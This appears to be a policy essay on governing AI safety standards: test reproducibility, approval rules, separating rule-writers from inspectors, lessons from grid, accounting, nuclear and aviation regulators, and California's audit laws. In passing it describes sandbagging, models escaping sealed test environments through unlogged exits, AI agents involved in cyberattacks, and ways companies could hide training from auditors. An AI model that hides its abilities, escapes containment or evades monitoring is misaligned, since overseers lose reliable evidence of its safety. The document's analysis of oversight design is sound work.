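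Published results seldom contain enough detail to settle such disagreements. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98% of 5,079 reported scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models copied at least some comparison scores from other reports, and only 8 of the 40 included any third-party testing.

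Even a published recipe may not be enough to reproduce an evaluation. When *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran public evaluations, one recipe selected different examples from the official version. In another case, the official record contained blank answers scored as zero, but the same model gave real answers in the rerun. A trial by a second team before approval would probably have caught both problems.

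### Gaming and held-out tests

A developer can exploit this variation. A model that escapes in 2% of runs, twice the limit, has a 6.5% chance of passing the agent test. But a developer that ran the test 20 times in private would have about a 74% chance of passing at least once, and could publish only that result. It could also try several reasonable set-ups and report only the one with the best result. The standard should therefore fix the set-up in advance and require developers to disclose every official attempt.

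A developer could game a test even more effectively by training the model on the questions. Held-out tests prevent this as long as the questions stay secret. The tester has to run the model where the developer cannot read the questions, because a developer that hosts the model could record them. Replacing questions regularly, as in Hassabis's quarterly updates, limits the damage from a leak. Secrecy is less useful against "sandbagging", in which a developer trains or prompts a model to hide an ability, because the model may recognise a dangerous subject without having seen the exact question.

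In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed of this type, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). As NIST (2026) describes it, outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a "sequestered" environment. NIST uses the same data and scoring method for every model. It publishes the results by name with a measure of uncertainty, which many evaluations omit.

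AITE is not yet a safety test. It launched with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but has set no date. Its *FAQs* warn that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones. The design protects against contaminated training data, but somebody would still have to show that a good score on a safety task predicts safe behaviour elsewhere.

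Secrecy makes that harder for outsiders to check. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, recommends maximum transparency by default, so that others can replicate an evaluation where feasible. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the international network of testing institutes agrees on reproducibility but has not settled what evaluators should keep back. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the test method at once and the questions after retiring them. That would not work for questions about weapons, which might stay dangerous long after the test ends.

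### One tester or several

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, and it could test in classified settings. A single team with that access can compare rival models on the same secret questions. But if its sealed test environment has an unlogged exit, every developer's model will look safer than it is.

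A second tester could find the exit if it had built its own environment. However, every extra team needs computing power and access to unreleased models, and if the teams share questions, each could leak them. Each team could instead write its own secret questions from one public specification, and all the sets could be run on a few reference models to check that they are equally hard. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. That work might eventually make replication less risky.

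The best arrangement may depend on the test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare four in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*: a public institute can develop an evaluation itself, develop it with hired experts, pay outsiders to develop it independently, or leave the job to AI companies. They would keep a test in-house if it checked for detailed bioweapon instructions, needed deep access to the model and might draw on classified information.

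For a study of whether a model helps people use unclassified biology, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They think having a range of independent developers would keep public institutes from becoming a "single point of failure", though it would also make quality harder to control. Their proposal is based on reasoning rather than a trial, and they acknowledge that several of their criteria depend on questions that researchers have barely studied.

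In the federal review of frontier models, Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both set the classified standard for hacking ability and decide which models meet it. Developers are then asked to give the government early access to those models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that giving both jobs to one agency leaves no outside expert able to catch errors.

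The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to new models, because the order doesn't include any.

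The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department. They would be most useful if they did more than review the NSA's paperwork. A centre could build its own version of the classified benchmark from the written specification, run it on models the NSA had already classified, and investigate every case where its result differed from the NSA's.

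## How many bodies should have to approve a standard

The Federation of American Scientists wants outside research centres to check the NSA's hacking standard, but it would leave the final decision to federal agencies. A centre could instead have a veto, so that a standard took effect only if both the centre and the agencies approved it. Or the law could let either one adopt a standard alone. The best choice depends mainly on whether adopting a bad standard does more harm than rejecting a good one, and on how often the two bodies would make the same mistake.

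### Both, either or one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In an organisation it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability *p*, both approve it with probability *p*². At least one approves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², since the project is blocked only if both reject it.

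The same arithmetic applies to draft standards. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound drafts and 20% of unsound ones. For the agent test, unsafe models would usually fail a test that follows a sound draft, but an unsound draft might rely on logs that miss an escape route. Suppose also that 30% of drafts are unsound, that rejecting a sound draft causes a loss of 1 unit, and that adopting an unsound one causes a loss of 10. A single reviewer's expected loss per draft is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.67. The last column of the table shows the expected loss if each mistake causes a loss of 1.

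| Approval needed | Sound drafts adopted | Unsound drafts adopted | Loss if a bad standard costs 10 | Loss if both mistakes cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 0.253 | 0.145 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 1.087 | 0.115 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 0.332 | 0.051 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 0.214 | 0.192 |

With two reviewers, requiring both to approve is much safer when approving a bad standard does ten times as much harm as losing a good one. When the two errors are equally harmful, it is better to let either reviewer approve. With these numbers, the two rules do equally well when approving a bad standard is about 1.3 times as harmful as losing a good one. The expected harm with a single reviewer is always exactly halfway between that of the other two rules, because *p*² and 1 − (1 − *p*)² average to *p*. A single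 reviewer therefore never beats both alternatives on accuracy, though using one is cheaper and usually faster.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to committees and asked how many members should have to agree, given that every extra review takes time. In this example, when the two kinds of error count equally, requiring approval from any two of three reviewers gives less than half the loss of the best two-reviewer rule. At the ten-to-one ratio, requiring all three to approve does better, but adding a fourth required approval would raise the loss from 0.214 to 0.246 because it would block too many sound drafts.

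Different AI standards need different ratios. The ratio should be high for a test that a model must pass before release, because customers and courts may treat a pass as proof of safety. It should probably be lower for a rule on reporting incidents. If the rule defines incidents too widely, safety staff will file some useless reports, and even if it defines them too narrowly, the authorities will hear about more incidents than they would without a rule.

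### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If their verdicts have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated verdicts, 1 for verdicts that always match), both approve a draft with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both approve an unsound draft is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the figure for independent reviewers. If their verdicts on sound drafts are equally correlated, the loss at the ten-to-one ratio rises from 0.253 to about 0.46. The second reviewer then provides only half the benefit that an independent one would.

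Shared staff, data or funders can all raise the correlation between the bodies' errors. Reviewers who trained in the same laboratory may overlook a risk that nobody there worked on. If they rely on the same test results, an unlogged exit in the test environment will mislead both, however carefully they read. A shared funder gives both a reason to be lenient about the same clauses, and may also make each more likely to approve an unsound draft.

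Suppose SAFA wrote standards and CAISSI had to approve them. The two bodies might still make similar mistakes if CAISSI hired mostly from SAFA's founding companies and judged the drafts on those companies' data. Two teams inside one agency could be more independent of each other if they had different backgrounds and ran their own tests.

A standards body could measure how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting some in trial drafts, such as an undefined term or a gap in the logs. If each reviewer misses 20% of the faults and their misses are independent, both should miss about 4%. If both miss 12%, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5, and the body should look for a different second reviewer before it adds a third.

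### Landau's case for duplication

The classic argument for letting public agencies overlap is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau thought airliners were reliable because they were highly redundant.

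Many reformers of the time wanted to remove duplication from government. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives the example of Robert McNamara's budgeting system at the Pentagon, which was meant to find overlaps, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighter aircraft, and replace them with a single best solution. It also traces Landau's reasoning to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Adding a second part often costs less than perfecting the first. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," nobody could detect its errors.

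His argument supports different approval rules depending on what might fail. If the danger is that a faulty standard will get through, both bodies should have to approve it, so that the extra reviewer can stop it. If the danger is that the only drafting body will produce nothing, its backup should be able to issue a standard alone.

Aircraft also show how redundancy can fail. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the airliner lost all three hydraulic systems. Each had its own pumps and fluid, and engineers had considered a triple failure practically impossible. More than 100 people died. The three systems protected the aircraft against a faulty pump but not against a single accident that damaged all three. Similarly, having several reviewers offers little protection against a fault in evidence they all share.

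### Delay, shirking and the cost of having no rule

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers have fixed error rates, but real reviewers may relax when they know that someone else will check. If this raised each reviewer's chance of approving an unsound draft from 20% to 45%, two reviewers who both had to approve would pass about 20% of unsound drafts, no better than one careful reviewer. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for ignoring this kind of behaviour. In his model, agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help a political leader whose aims they don't share, but several agencies can also achieve less than one if each leaves the effort to the others.

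Drafters respond to the approval rule too. If they expect a second reviewer to demand concessions, they can add a loophole to trade away. If one approval is enough, they can keep submitting the draft until they find a lenient reviewer. If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of approving an unsound draft, it has a 67% chance of adoption.

The model also leaves out time, although a second review can take months and a rejected draft may return improved. More seriously for safety standards, the ten-to-one ratio assumes that going without a rule does little harm. Suppose the ratio were reversed, so that losing a sound standard did 10 units of harm and adopting an unsound one did 1. The expected loss would be 0.178 if either reviewer could approve, 0.76 with one reviewer and 1.342 if both had to agree. Caution about approving new rules therefore makes sense only if people are reasonably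 safe without them.

### Two keys for the power grid

American electricity companies follow grid standards that two bodies must agree on. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a self-regulatory organisation, writes the standards for the high-voltage grid, a role it has had under US law since 2006, according to *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write the text itself. The SEC has a similar role when it approves FINRA's rules, as does the European Commission when it cites standards, whereas each NATO ally approves doctrine only for its own forces.

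In practice, a standard has normally needed three approvals, two within NERC and one from FERC, the regulator. A ballot of utilities, generators, large customers and others had to support a draft by a weighted two-thirds majority before NERC's board could consider it. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010) describes how this ballot blocked an order from the regulator.

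In 2007 FERC told NERC to make grid owners identify the component that limits how much power each facility can carry. Owners of critical facilities would also have to say how much more power those facilities could carry without that limit. Some companies objected that this was a commercial matter, but nobody formally challenged the order. In November 2008 the revised standard won 70.01% of the weighted vote. Because some opponents had attached comments, NERC's rules required a second ballot, in which support fell to 57.37% and the project ended. NERC then started again without the disputed requirement. In September 2010, more than three years after the order, FERC was still demanding that NERC respond to it.

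By then FERC had told NERC to change its rules so that a ballot could not cancel an order. NERC and several trade associations protested that this would let the regulator dictate the text. FERC replied that NERC had to submit something, but could propose a different solution if it dealt with the same concern equally well. The Canadian Electricity Association feared that the order would weaken NERC's position in Canada, where NERC's standards also apply. That is one practical reason not to have a national regulator write the standards.

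NERC's board later had a special power to complete a standard when balloting failed to produce one that met an order from FERC. The board did not use this power for more than a decade, then used it twice in 2024, according to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025). The two cases concerned how solar, wind and battery plants respond to grid disturbances, and cold weather.

### Fourteen years to a cold-weather rule

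Extreme cold can freeze power plants' instruments and interrupt their fuel supply when people need the most heating. Most of the dates below come from FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) and FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | A freeze forces operators in Texas and the Southwest to cut off customers |
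| August 2011 | A joint report recommends better winter protection for power plants |
| January 2014 and January 2018 | Cold weather causes two more grid emergencies |
| July 2019 | Another joint report recommends new or revised standards |
| February 2021 | More than 4.5 million people in Texas lose power and at least 210 people die |
| June to August 2021 | NERC submits its first cold-weather revisions and FERC approves them |
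| October 2022 to February 2023 | NERC submits a dedicated standard; FERC approves it and orders changes |
| February to June 2024 | NERC submits a second version; FERC approves it and orders more changes |
| April to September 2025 | NERC submits a third version; FERC approves it, with effect from 1 October |

After the 2011 freeze, NERC declined to develop a mandatory standard, and the recommendations became voluntary guidance, according to Utility Dive (2021). Richard Glick, FERC's chairman at the time of the 2021 report, complained that the recommendations "were not acted on" (FERC, 2021). But FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard and did not. For most of the decade, the need for FERC's approval caused no delay, because FERC had no draft to approve. Each body could wait for the other to act first, much as Ting's agencies do.

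The 2021 joint report lists several of the 2011 recommendations that could have helped prevent the later disaster if companies had followed them. But a NERC standard would have dealt with only part of the problem, because many gas-fired plants ran short of fuel and NERC has no authority over the gas industry.

Review by FERC, the second approving body, took less than half the time even after NERC began to submit drafts. Each review lasted roughly two to five months. In the 46 months between the final report on the disaster in November 2021 and the approval of the third version in September 2025, FERC had a draft of the dedicated standard under review for about 13. NERC and the industry used most of the rest to write and rewrite it.

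FERC's reviews also improved the text. The second version let a plant's owner refuse to install freeze protection under an ambiguous exemption that mentioned "unreasonable cost" and "good business practices". FERC made NERC clarify the exemption, have each claim checked and shorten the deadlines for repairs. The companies voting in NERC's ballot had a financial interest in a generous exemption and FERC did not, so the two reviewers were unlikely to make the same mistake about it. They are not fully independent, though, because the U.S. Code's *Statute (FPA 215)* requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

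The third version lets owners seek an exemption if freeze protection would force them to retire a plant early or cancel a new one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told FERC that inspectors could not judge such claims objectively. FERC approved the standard anyway and ordered NERC to report data every two years for a limited period. The data should show how owners use the exemptions.

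For another set of standards, drafting also took far longer than the second approval. In 2023 FERC ordered work on the risks from solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. NERC submitted standards for modelling these plants in November 2025, and FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved them in February.

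NERC has started to change that part of the process. Its 2025 review found that membership of the ballot body had fallen by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and that some companies could not keep up with the number of drafts. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026), from MRO, one of NERC's regional partners, describes plans for simpler ballots, pools of experts and a faster route for urgent projects. An early test may come from AI, because in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for large computing facilities, whose changing demand for power can disturb the grid. By October NERC had submitted rules for registering the owners and operators of these facilities, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

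### A second key for AI standards

If Congress required a federal agency to approve SAFA's standards, the agency could follow FERC's practice of approving an imperfect text and ordering changes by a deadline. While NERC wrote the third version of its cold-weather rule, generators had a weaker version to follow, which was better than having none. The practice would suit an incident-reporting rule, but it would be riskier for a release test. If developers released dangerous models because the models had passed a faulty test, people might have been safer with no test.

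The agency would also need a remedy if SAFA failed to produce a standard. FERC can only repeat its orders or impose penalties, whereas the European Commission can, as a last resort, write the missing text itself. As a middle course, the law could let either body issue a temporary rule after a serious incident. The rule would lapse after six months unless both bodies approved it, so one approval would be enough while the lack of a rule was the greater danger. Companies that disliked the rule would have a reason to stall the second approval until the rule lapsed, so the law should give the second body a deadline for its decision.

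## Separating those who write the rules from those who inspect and enforce

When FERC reviews a grid standard that NERC wrote, both bodies work on the same text. When functions are separated, by contrast, the people who write a rule do not inspect companies or punish them. This may make it harder for a company to win over everyone whose decisions affect it, but the people who write the rule may never hear what the inspectors have learned.

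### Why divided knowledge makes collusion harder

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Laffont and Martimort modelled regulators who would help a company hide bad news if it paid them to. They showed that dividing the regulators' tasks and their means of monitoring can limit the damage.

Suppose an AI company has a fault in its logs and another in its shutdown system. Reporting one fault would cause a delay that costs the company $6 million, and reporting both would cost it $8 million. A single inspector who finds both can therefore demand almost $8 million to stay silent, and the government would have to offer a reward of about $8 million to keep that inspector honest.

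Now suppose one inspector checks the logs, another checks the shutdown system, and neither knows what the other has found. The log inspector's silence is worth $6 million to the company if the other inspector finds nothing, but only $2 million if the other reports a fault, because the company then faces most of the delay anyway. A log inspector who wants to be sure the company will accept can therefore ask for no more than $2 million. The same is true of the other inspector, so rewards of just over $2 million each, or about $4 million in total, would keep both honest.

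This protection works only if the inspectors are cautious. A log inspector who thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other inspector had found nothing could expect to gain more by demanding $6 million. Laffont and Martimort likewise limit their result to offers that the company would accept whatever its circumstances. The protection also disappears if the inspectors share what they know and bargain together. Real regulators rarely take bribes, but the same logic applies to subtler favours, such as the prospect of a well-paid job.

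Separation has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compared two regulators with one. With two, the company profits less from what only it knows, but the outcome is less efficient. In practice, two bodies may both inspect the same records or give a company conflicting instructions, since neither bears the burden of the other's demands.

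### Regulators with one mission or several

Some evidence from real agencies also favours separation. The White House budget office rated about 1,000 federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) used the part of each rating that measured results to calculate an average score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
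| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another mission | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed missions scored nine points below the other 106 taken together, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

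The mixed agencies scored about equally badly on their regulatory and other programmes, so regulation doesn't seem to explain their low scores. Confusion about priorities may partly explain them. In surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere.

These ratings are imperfect because the George W. Bush administration produced them, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. More importantly, Carrigan's comparison does not test whether the same agency should write rules and inspect companies, because he counts an agency that does both as having one regulatory mission. His mixed agencies combined regulation with other work, such as providing services or distributing grants. The result is therefore a better argument against asking an AI regulator to promote the AI industry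 than against letting it both write and enforce rules. All three bills in Congress raise this concern because they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business.

Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always split such agencies. His example is the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and sets monetary policy. At a 2010 hearing, its chairman and a former chairman argued that contact with banks gave the agency information it needed for both jobs. Critics replied that it had officials inside Lehman Brothers and still failed to stop the bank from hiding its debts. Congress left the Federal Reserve in charge of supervision but gave consumer protection to a new bureau. In a later book with the same title, Carrigan (2017) challenges the view that competing missions explain disasters such as the 2010 Gulf oil spill.

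### Accounting rules, auditors and the SEC

The SEC has had legal power over the accounting rules for public companies since the 1930s, but it has mostly let private bodies write them. Until 1973 the Accounting Principles Board, part of the accountants' professional association, wrote the rules. Its members worked part-time, and many kept jobs at accounting firms. These members had a reason to soften any proposed rule that would reduce their clients' reported profits.

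The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the Accounting Principles Board in 1973. Its seven full-time, paid members had to give up their previous jobs. FASB writes the rules but cannot punish anyone, while the Securities and Exchange Commission takes action against companies that break them. Full-time members can still come under pressure. In 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress threatened to legislate unless FASB relaxed its rules on valuing banks' assets, and FASB relaxed them within weeks.

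The 1973 reform left auditors largely in charge of policing each other. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding large debts. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. The telecoms company WorldCom failed in 2002, costing its shareholders about $180 billion, according to the advocacy group Better Markets. Neither company's auditors had stopped the misconduct in time.

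Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for auditors, registers and inspects their firms, and disciplines them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. American accounting therefore uses both models. One body writes the rules for companies and another enforces them, while the PCAOB does both for auditors. Its inspectors can directly tell the colleagues who write auditing standards which ones are failing.

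In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to merge the PCAOB into the SEC. The House narrowly passed a bill to do so in May, and Senate Republicans proposed something similar in June, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). SEC Chair Paul Atkins said his agency could take over the work if it had the money. But the PCAOB's budget was $400 million, and the SEC had saved only $100 million from staff departures, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB* (2025).

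Six former PCAOB board members objected to merging the board with the SEC, saying its inspections had significantly improved audits, according to Thomson Reuters. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?* lists other objections, including that China would probably not let the SEC continue the PCAOB's inspections there and that taxpayers would have to cover costs that companies and accounting firms now pay. Congress left the merger out of the final law.

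Since then the SEC has reshaped the PCAOB without a new law. It approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4% (SEC, 2026), and a week later appointed a new chairman and three other new members. In March the SEC began hiring for its own group to enforce auditing rules. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main body that punishes auditors.

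The SEC has a practical case for taking on more of this work. The PCAOB must keep its investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant says that audit firms drag them out to delay the publicity. Another complaint is that the SEC's and PCAOB's rules on auditors' independence overlap and sometimes conflict. A senior SEC official wants the PCAOB to drop its version, according to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*, though critics fear this could weaken the safeguards.

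The PCAOB was still operating in December 2026. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November 2026, including one for super intelligence. But its experience suggests that a body can keep its legal status and still lose much of its independence if another agency controls its budget and appointments.

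### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts questioned whether its rules for emergency cooling systems were strict enough. Critics accused it of playing down such doubts to avoid slowing the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC still writes safety rules, licenses and inspects plants, and punishes violations.

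In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage. The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both knew about that incident, but neither made sure the staff at Three Mile Island learned from it.

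Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to share such lessons. INPO writes performance objectives that go beyond the NRC's rules. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, score it and discuss the results privately with its managers. A poor score can raise a plant's insurance costs, but INPO cannot fine or close a plant.

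INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. An industry body like SAFA might have similar trouble with a stubborn member if no regulator could step in.

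The two inspectors can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the damage. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for an inspection. Its inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced that decision, even though Congress had removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power in 1974.

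### Aviation

In American aviation, the FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and punishes violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, in 1974. This separation helps because an agency that approved an aircraft has little reason to look hard for mistakes in its own approval.

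The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the FAA, but it can only make recommendations, to which the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days. In 1988 the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire-extinguishing systems in cargo holds that lacked them, but the FAA decided they would cost too much. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The NTSB named the FAA's decision as one of the causes, and the FAA required the equipment in 1998.

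Checks on new aircraft are less independent of the manufacturers. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing managed its own authorised employees under the FAA's supervision.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. They also agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

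After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX later than China and the European Union did. The FAA may have been slower to act because it would have had to admit a mistake in its own certification.

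Here the FAA separated writing rules from checking compliance badly, because many of the checks were done by people who worked for the company they were checking. The FAA also lost knowledge it needed to supervise them. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work, and barred it from delegating checks on some critical new features until it had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would respond. Amodei's FAA-style proposal for AI would also allow private testers, so it would need similar limits.

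### What separate bodies fail to tell each other

Inspectors see which clauses companies misread and which dangers no clause covers. If they work for a different organisation from the drafters, the drafters may learn this late or not at all. But a single agency can have the same problem. The NRC had information about the first Davis-Besse incident and did not make good use of it.

Each of several bodies may also expect another to act, as FERC and NERC did over cold weather. From 1997 the UK divided responsibility for financial stability among the Bank of England, the Financial Services Authority and the Treasury. In 2007 customers of Northern Rock queued to withdraw their money in the country's first major bank run for more than a century. A parliamentary committee later criticised the authorities because nobody had clearly been in charge. The Bank of England resumed supervising banks in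 2013.

Clear duties can reduce both problems. The law could require AI inspectors to send the drafters a list of unclear or missing clauses every quarter, and require the drafters to answer by a deadline, as the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB. It could also name one body to lead in an emergency. Inspectors at different bodies could file their findings before sharing them with each other. That would keep much of the protection in Laffont and Martimort's model, because neither inspector would know what the other had found when a company made an offer.

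### California's first year under SB 53

SB 53 relies on AI companies to write many of their own rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise it for making false statements about its compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design suitable practices and disclose their evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims.

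Verification has been the weaker part of California's frontier AI law. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. The law took effect before the Office of Emergency Services had released its official reporting system. The office gave developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a developer "discovers" it, a word the law does not define. A company could argue that it discovered an escape only when its investigation ended, weeks after the first alarm.

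The office's checks are still hard to judge because the incident reports are confidential. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must build up its capacity for outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Enforcement has moved faster. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, the same week Newsom's panel published its recommendations, as CalMatters reported. He did not have to wait for the Legislature to define an incident.

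### Independent verification organisations

SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, is meant to provide some of the missing expertise. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate private auditors as independent verification organisations. It gives the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria, but an executive order moved the deadline up to May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The agency must also set procedures for suspending verifiers or removing their designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records and security lapses.

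An applicant to be a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether it qualifies. A verifier may therefore design the test it runs, and a company could look for a verifier with an easy test.

A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

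Companies can pay verifiers directly at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No company has to hire a verifier. An audit may help a company that is sued over harm from an AI system, because SB 813 makes the audit relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Investigators may also need expensive help from the company they are investigating. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, but the later federal guidance recommends using a different family.

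SB 813 gives verifiers no right to see a company's models or records, so their access depends on what the company agrees to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit that show how much access matters. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
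| 1 | A few weeks, mostly testing the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, with internal documents and direct evidence | Selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to company activities | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
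| 4 | Continuous, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor could report that a model showed no sign of being able to help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could confirm that the company had followed its own rules before releasing the model only at level 2. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 impractical at present. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

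Auditors at the higher levels would need to interview staff and see notes from safety meetings and records of how the company used its computing power. To protect trade secrets, they could work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

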